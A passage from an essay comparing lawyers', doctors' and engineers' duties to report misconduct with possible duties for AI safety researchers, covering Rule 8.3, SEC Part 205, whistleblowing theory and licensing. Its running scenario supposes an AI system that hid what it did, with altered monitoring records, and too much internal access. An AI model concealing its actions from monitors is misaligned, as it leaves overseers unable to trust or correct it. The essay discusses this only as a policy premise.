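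The Illinois Supreme Court suspended Himmel for a year for failing to report Casey. It held that the instructions of his client, Forsberg, were no defence, and noted that an earlier report might have spared other members of the public. Illinois exempted only privileged information at the time, and Forsberg's was not privileged, partly because she had discussed it in front of her mother and her fiancé. The ABA's wording exempts information protected by Rule 1.6, which covers much more than the privilege does, so under that wording Himmel could probably have stayed silent lawfully.

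His agreement resembles the exit papers that OpenAI used until 2024, because both required people to promise silence to secure something they had already earned. An Illinois lawyer asked to draft a promise of silence about another lawyer's theft can now refuse on the ground that she might lose her licence. An AI researcher asked to sign a promise of silence has no comparable excuse for refusing.

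Lawyers still struggle to apply the duty. According to Illinois Courts, 288 of the 4,083 calls to a lawyers' inquiry programme in 2018 were about when to report another lawyer.

A professional duty can even lead a court to deny a lawyer a remedy for dismissal. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), an in-house lawyer told his company's president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of defective kidney dialysis equipment, and the company dismissed him. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to let him sue for retaliatory discharge. It reasoned partly that the profession's rules already required him to reveal information that would prevent death or serious injury, so protecting the public did not require letting him sue. This seems harsh, because a lawyer can lose her job for following the rules and be unable to sue over it. California lets in-house lawyers bring such claims in some circumstances.

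### Reporting up the ladder

Sometimes the wrongdoer is the lawyer's own employer. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress told the SEC to write a rule for this situation. The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), usually called Part 205, applies to lawyers who represent companies with registered securities in SEC matters. The duty begins when such a lawyer becomes aware of credible evidence of a material violation, such as a securities fraud or a serious breach of fiduciary duty. It then has four steps:

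1. She immediately tells the chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it. If he concludes that there is no violation, he must tell her why. Otherwise he must take all reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately.
3. If she does not reasonably believe that the company has responded appropriately within a reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.
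4. If the directors' response is also inadequate, she must explain her reasons to them and to the executives she told.

The lawyer's mandatory steps end inside the company. She may, but need not, reveal confidential information to the SEC, for instance to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. The SEC believes that lawyers may report to it even where their state's confidentiality rules forbid this, according to WilmerHale's *Attorneys Caught in the Ethical Crosshairs* (2014).

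A junior lawyer complies by telling her supervisor, who then takes on the duty. Lawyers who break the rule risk civil penalties and a ban from practising before the SEC. A lawyer who thinks the company dismissed her for reporting may tell the board so, but Part 205 gives her no right to sue. She would have to sue under the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as the Ninth Circuit has allowed in-house lawyers to do.

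Part 205 fits the researcher's position better than Rule 8.3, because it concerns the conduct of the organisation she works for. Under a similar rule for AI safety, her managers would have to give her reasons for the decision, not merely tell her that the right people had made it. If the reasons were poor, she could go to the board. The rule would still need an outside body that could receive her report and act if the board did nothing.

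### What lawyers may not say

The legal profession also restricts its members' criticism of judges. Model Rule 8.2 forbids lawyers to make statements about a judge's integrity or qualifications that they know are false, or to make them with reckless disregard for whether they are true. According to the comment in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 8.2 Judicial and Legal Officials*, "honest and candid opinions" help improve the administration of justice.

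That is much less restrictive than a non-disparagement clause, which also forbids true statements. In *Standing Committee v. Yagman* (1995), the Ninth Circuit reversed the suspension of a Los Angeles lawyer who had called a federal judge ignorant and dishonest, largely because it treated the insults as opinion. Some state courts are stricter and discipline a lawyer for an accusation that a reasonable lawyer would not have made, even if she sincerely believed it.

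Lawyers have less freedom to speak while a case is pending. *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991) arose after cocaine and travellers' cheques that police had used in an undercover operation disappeared from a Las Vegas vault, and a grand jury indicted the vault's owner. His lawyer, Dominic Gentile, held a press conference and said a police detective was more likely to be the thief. A jury acquitted the owner six months later, but Nevada's disciplinary authorities decided that Gentile deserved a private reprimand.

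In Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada, the U.S. Supreme Court decided two questions 5–4, and only Justice O'Connor was in both majorities. The first majority held that a state may discipline lawyers in a pending case for public statements with a "substantial likelihood" of prejudicing it, although the state would have to show a greater danger before punishing a newspaper. The second majority reversed the punishment of Gentile, a defence lawyer, because Nevada's rule appeared to let him describe the general nature of the defence but was too vague for him to know where that permission ended.

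The first majority justified the stricter standard by pointing out that lawyers have special access to information and that the public is likely to treat their statements as authoritative. An AI developer could make both points about its researchers. But the Court also relied on the fact that the restriction was neutral between points of view and only postponed a lawyer's comments until the trial was over. A lifelong non-disparagement clause has neither feature, because it forbids only negative opinions and never expires.

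### How often doctors report their colleagues

Many American states require doctors to report colleagues who are unfit to practise because of drink, drugs or illness, and the American Medical Association considers reporting an ethical obligation. *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) examined whether doctors report such colleagues by surveying a random sample of 3,500 doctors from seven specialties. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 (64.4%) responded.

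Only 64% of the doctors surveyed completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 17% of those surveyed (309 doctors) had direct knowledge of such a colleague in their own hospital or practice. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent case.

The researchers also asked the 309 respondents whether they had kept quiet during those years, and why. The most common reason was believing that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%), followed by believing that nothing would happen (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). A stronger law against retaliation would therefore have removed only one of the main reasons for silence. An AI developer could address the other two by recording who is responsible for each report and telling staff what came of it.

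Doctors in hospitals reported 76% of the time, but those in solo or two-person practices only 44%. A doctor with one partner may find it hard to report the person she relies on, though the survey did not test that explanation. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported less often than graduates of American ones (45% against 73%). If they reported less because they felt less secure, AI developers may see the same pattern, since many of their engineers depend on an employer for a visa.

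An AMA trustee found the survey reassuring, telling American Medical News (2010) that only about 5% of all the doctors surveyed had failed to report, because so few had known of a problem. Matthew Wynia of the AMA's ethics institute was less reassured. Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues* recounts his editorial, which said that individual doctors cannot always be relied on to report. Wynia's view is more convincing, because doctors who know of no unfit colleague have nothing to report, and about a third of those who did know of one failed to report.

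These are doctors' own accounts, so the true rate of reporting may be lower. The survey shows that many doctors ignore their legal duty to report, but it did not compare doctors who had this duty with doctors who had none, so it does not show how many would report without it.

No later national survey appears to have repeated the exercise. A small survey from 2025, *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, concerns doctors who are the subject of reports. Of roughly 120 who answered, 62.3% said that hospitals applied their review process inconsistently, and only 27.9% said they always learned when somebody had filed a report. One complained that the department's chair "targets enemies". Doctors with a grievance were probably keener to answer, so the figures don't reliably show how common abuse is. They are still a reason to let an accused engineer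 reply before her employer acts on an anonymous report.

### Codes for engineers and computing professionals

The main engineering and computing codes are closer to the researcher's problem because they cover dangerous systems as well as dishonest people. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), all based in the United States, publish the best-known codes.

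| Code | What a member should report | Who can enforce it | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Danger to life or property after someone overrules her judgement; breaches of the code | The society, against members; state boards enforce their own, often similar, rules against licensed engineers | Expulsion by the society; loss of licence from a state board |
| IEEE | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | The IEEE, against members | Expulsion |
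| ACM | Signs of risks in a system that might result in harm | The ACM, against members | Expulsion |

The NSPE code requires a member whose warning the company rejects to notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". She may reveal an employer's information only with consent or where the law or the code authorises it. She may express technical opinions in public if she knows the facts and is competent in the subject. Few of the rules for other industries combine a duty to report with an express permission to criticise, as this code does.

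The ACM's code would most clearly cover altered monitoring records, because under it computing professionals should report signs of risk in a system whether or not anyone has misbehaved. According to the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if their leaders do nothing, but careless reports can do harm. The IEEE's code commits members not to retaliate against people who report violations of it.

These duties have little force against AI staff. A researcher can decline to join any of the three organisations, and if the ACM expelled her, she could keep working. State licensing boards have real power, but most American engineers have no licence. California, for example, exempts many employees of manufacturing, research and other industrial companies from licensing.

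The codes also do little to protect people who obey them. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who doubted that its automatic train control was safe. They had raised their worries with managers and then with a member of BART's board. Months later a train failed to respond to its speed commands and ran off the end of the line at Fremont.

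When the engineers sued, the IEEE filed a brief arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an implied duty to protect the public, and that an employer who dismisses her for doing so breaks the contract. No court ruled on the argument, because the engineers settled for $75,000. They had at first denied being the source of the complaint, and that denial would have hurt them at trial.

### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is obligatory

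A code can tell an engineer to speak without explaining why she should give up her job to do it. The philosopher Richard De George offered an influential answer in the 1980s by separating whistleblowing that is morally *permitted* from whistleblowing that is *obligatory*. On his account an employee may go public if:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
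2. she has reported the danger to her immediate superior; and
3. having got no effective response, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She is obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer; and
5. she has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

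The researcher could meet the first three conditions and still not be obliged to speak out. Her employer's confidentiality rules forbid her to take the logs home, so she may have no documents. If no regulator has clear power to stop the release, she may also doubt that speaking out would work.

One objection is that a company can remove its employees' obligation by guarding its records closely and ignoring criticism, and such companies probably need whistleblowers most. De George could reply that he was asking when morality *demands* that someone risk her livelihood, and that it shouldn't demand a sacrifice likely to achieve nothing. That reply is fair for the fifth condition but weaker for the fourth, because an investigator with legal powers could obtain the documents that the employee can't.

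Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George was wrong to treat whistleblowers like passers-by who could prevent a harm, because they are usually participants. On Davis's theory, an employee must reveal what she learned through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation if she justifiably and correctly believes that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Her obligation comes from complicity, so it doesn't depend on whether speaking out will succeed.

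Suppose the company cites the researcher's tests when it releases the model, although it has ignored what she found in the logs. Her work is then helping to mislead the public, and on Davis's theory she has a strong reason to correct the false impression. She doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe will follow, because misleading people about a serious danger can be wrong even if no harm results.

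But suppose an engineer in the billing department sees the same logs by accident. His work contributes nothing to the release, so on the complicity account he has no obligation to speak, even if one anonymous email would prevent a disaster without harming him. That seems wrong. Davis can say that a different principle, such as a duty to rescue people when it is easy, covers the billing engineer. But then complicity explains only some of the duty to blow the whistle, and the duty again extends to passers-by.

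Neither philosopher's argument shows that the law should punish silence. People have many moral obligations that no court enforces. Both theories also depend on judgements about wrongdoing, which an employer or a prosecutor could easily make too harshly after an accident.

### Testing the comparison with AI staff

The argument for giving AI staff a professional's duty to report runs roughly as follows:

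1. Lawyers, doctors and engineers see misconduct that outsiders can't detect.
2. If they keep quiet, people may suffer serious harm.
3. Their professions are therefore right to make them report it.
4. AI safety staff are in the same position.
5. So AI safety staff should owe the same duty.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and they apply to AI staff at least as well as to lawyers. The third is less certain, because the evidence from doctors shows that many disregard the duty to report but doesn't show how much good the duty does. Most of the argument's problems are in the fourth premise.

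Himmel could have reported Casey to a commission that neither man controlled, and its investigation could have led to Casey losing his licence. AI researchers have no such body to report to. California's Attorney General can sue a developer over certain violations but has no general authority to decide whether a safety engineer did her job competently or whether a manager overruled her for bad reasons.

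A disciplinary body would also need a standard to apply. Lawyers agree that stealing a client's money is misconduct, but AI developers have no similar agreement about how many days of testing a model needs or how much access it should have inside the company. If researchers had a duty to report each other's misconduct, two competent researchers who disagreed about the same results might each feel obliged to report the other.

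The protection a licence gives matters as much as the threat of losing it. If a company dismisses a lawyer for refusing to hide a fraud, any lawyer it hires in her place will owe the same duties, so it gains little from the dismissal. But an AI developer can replace a stubborn researcher with someone who has no professional duty. The law could require both of them to report without licensing them, but they would then bear the burden of professional status without its protection.

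Rule 8.3 doesn't require a lawyer to disclose her client's confidences, and the person she would report is usually someone other than the client. AI staff have no clients of their own. If a rule for them treated the employer as the client, a similar exception would let the company block almost every report on confidentiality grounds. Treating the public as the client would avoid this, but the public can't instruct a researcher or consent to a disclosure.

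Finally, professional rules mainly concern people who are dishonest or unfit, whereas the researcher wants to report that a system hid what it did and that her employer gave it too much access. Medicine handles the two kinds of report separately. Federal rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors. Even in a licensed profession, the legal duty to report a product's failure falls on organisations. This supports putting the duty on the developer, as SB 53 does, but gives little support to extending it to every engineer.

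The comparison works much better for a few kinds of human misconduct. If an engineer fakes the results of a safety test, or a manager deletes a report to keep it from the board, everyone in the field would recognise the act as wrong without needing a theory of AI risk. A duty to report deliberate falsification or concealment would closely resemble Rule 8.3, though it would still need a trustworthy recipient and protection for the person reporting.

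### Whether AI development could become a profession

All these differences describe AI development as it is now, and professions have changed before. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion killed about 300 people, most of them children, at a school in New London. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes a similar licensing requirement for engineers who build commercial AI products. She would also push them to develop technical and ethical standards for each field of use, and make them responsible for policing themselves. She argues that engineers build bad systems because they don't know how to build better ones or because their employers tell them not to.

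A licence could help with the second problem if a developer needed a licensed engineer to sign a frontier model's safety assessment before releasing the model. If one engineer refused, the company would have to persuade another, who would risk her own licence by signing. An engineer who now has only her opinion to set against her manager's would gain leverage, because the company would need her signature.

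The idea has attracted interest beyond law reviews. *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) presents a Fordham law professor's case for an ethics code that would help developers put safety before profit. *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to* (Thompson, 2026) calls for a Hippocratic oath for the technology industry. An oath alone would be much weaker than a licence. Unless somebody can punish people for breaking it, an oath creates no duty to report like the one in Rule 8.3, and it does not deter employers from dismissing someone for keeping it.

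Companies have meanwhile been writing codes of conduct for their AI systems. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft that would forbid its AI to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. Microsoft plans to train its models on the code, which may make them safer, but the code places no duty on the staff who train the models and gives those staff no protection.

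Earlier attempts to license software engineers are discouraging. American licensing authorities introduced a professional examination in software engineering in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Hardly any employer required the licence, so engineers had little reason to sit the examination. Around 2000 the ACM had opposed licensing because it believed the field's knowledge was too immature, so a licence would give the public false assurance. Knowledge of how to make advanced AI safe is surely less mature today than knowledge of ordinary software was then. Sharma's proposal avoids the problem of low demand by making the licence compulsory, but this makes the ACM's objection more serious, since engineers would need to pass an examination whose correct answers experts still dispute.

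Under self-policing, the staff of a few companies would probably write the standards and sit on the disciplinary panels, because those companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. A researcher might end up reporting a manager to a panel of his former colleagues.

Licensing could also restrict public criticism. Mats Järlström, an electronics engineer in Oregon, calculated that the state's traffic lights didn't allow enough time for turning cars and sent his work to the licensing board. The board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence and for calling himself an engineer. In 2018 a federal court ruled that the state's restriction on the title "engineer" violated the First Amendment. A licensed AI researcher could make the same argument against her licensing board, because it would be part of the government, but the board would have the power to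 punish her as well as her employer.

A developer could give its staff one useful part of professional status without waiting for a legislature, by writing the ACM's code into their employment contracts and promising not to punish anyone for following it. The IEEE's lawyers argued that the BART engineers' contracts implied a similar term. If the company then dismissed the researcher for reporting the altered records, she could sue for breach of an express promise without persuading a judge that she belonged to a profession.
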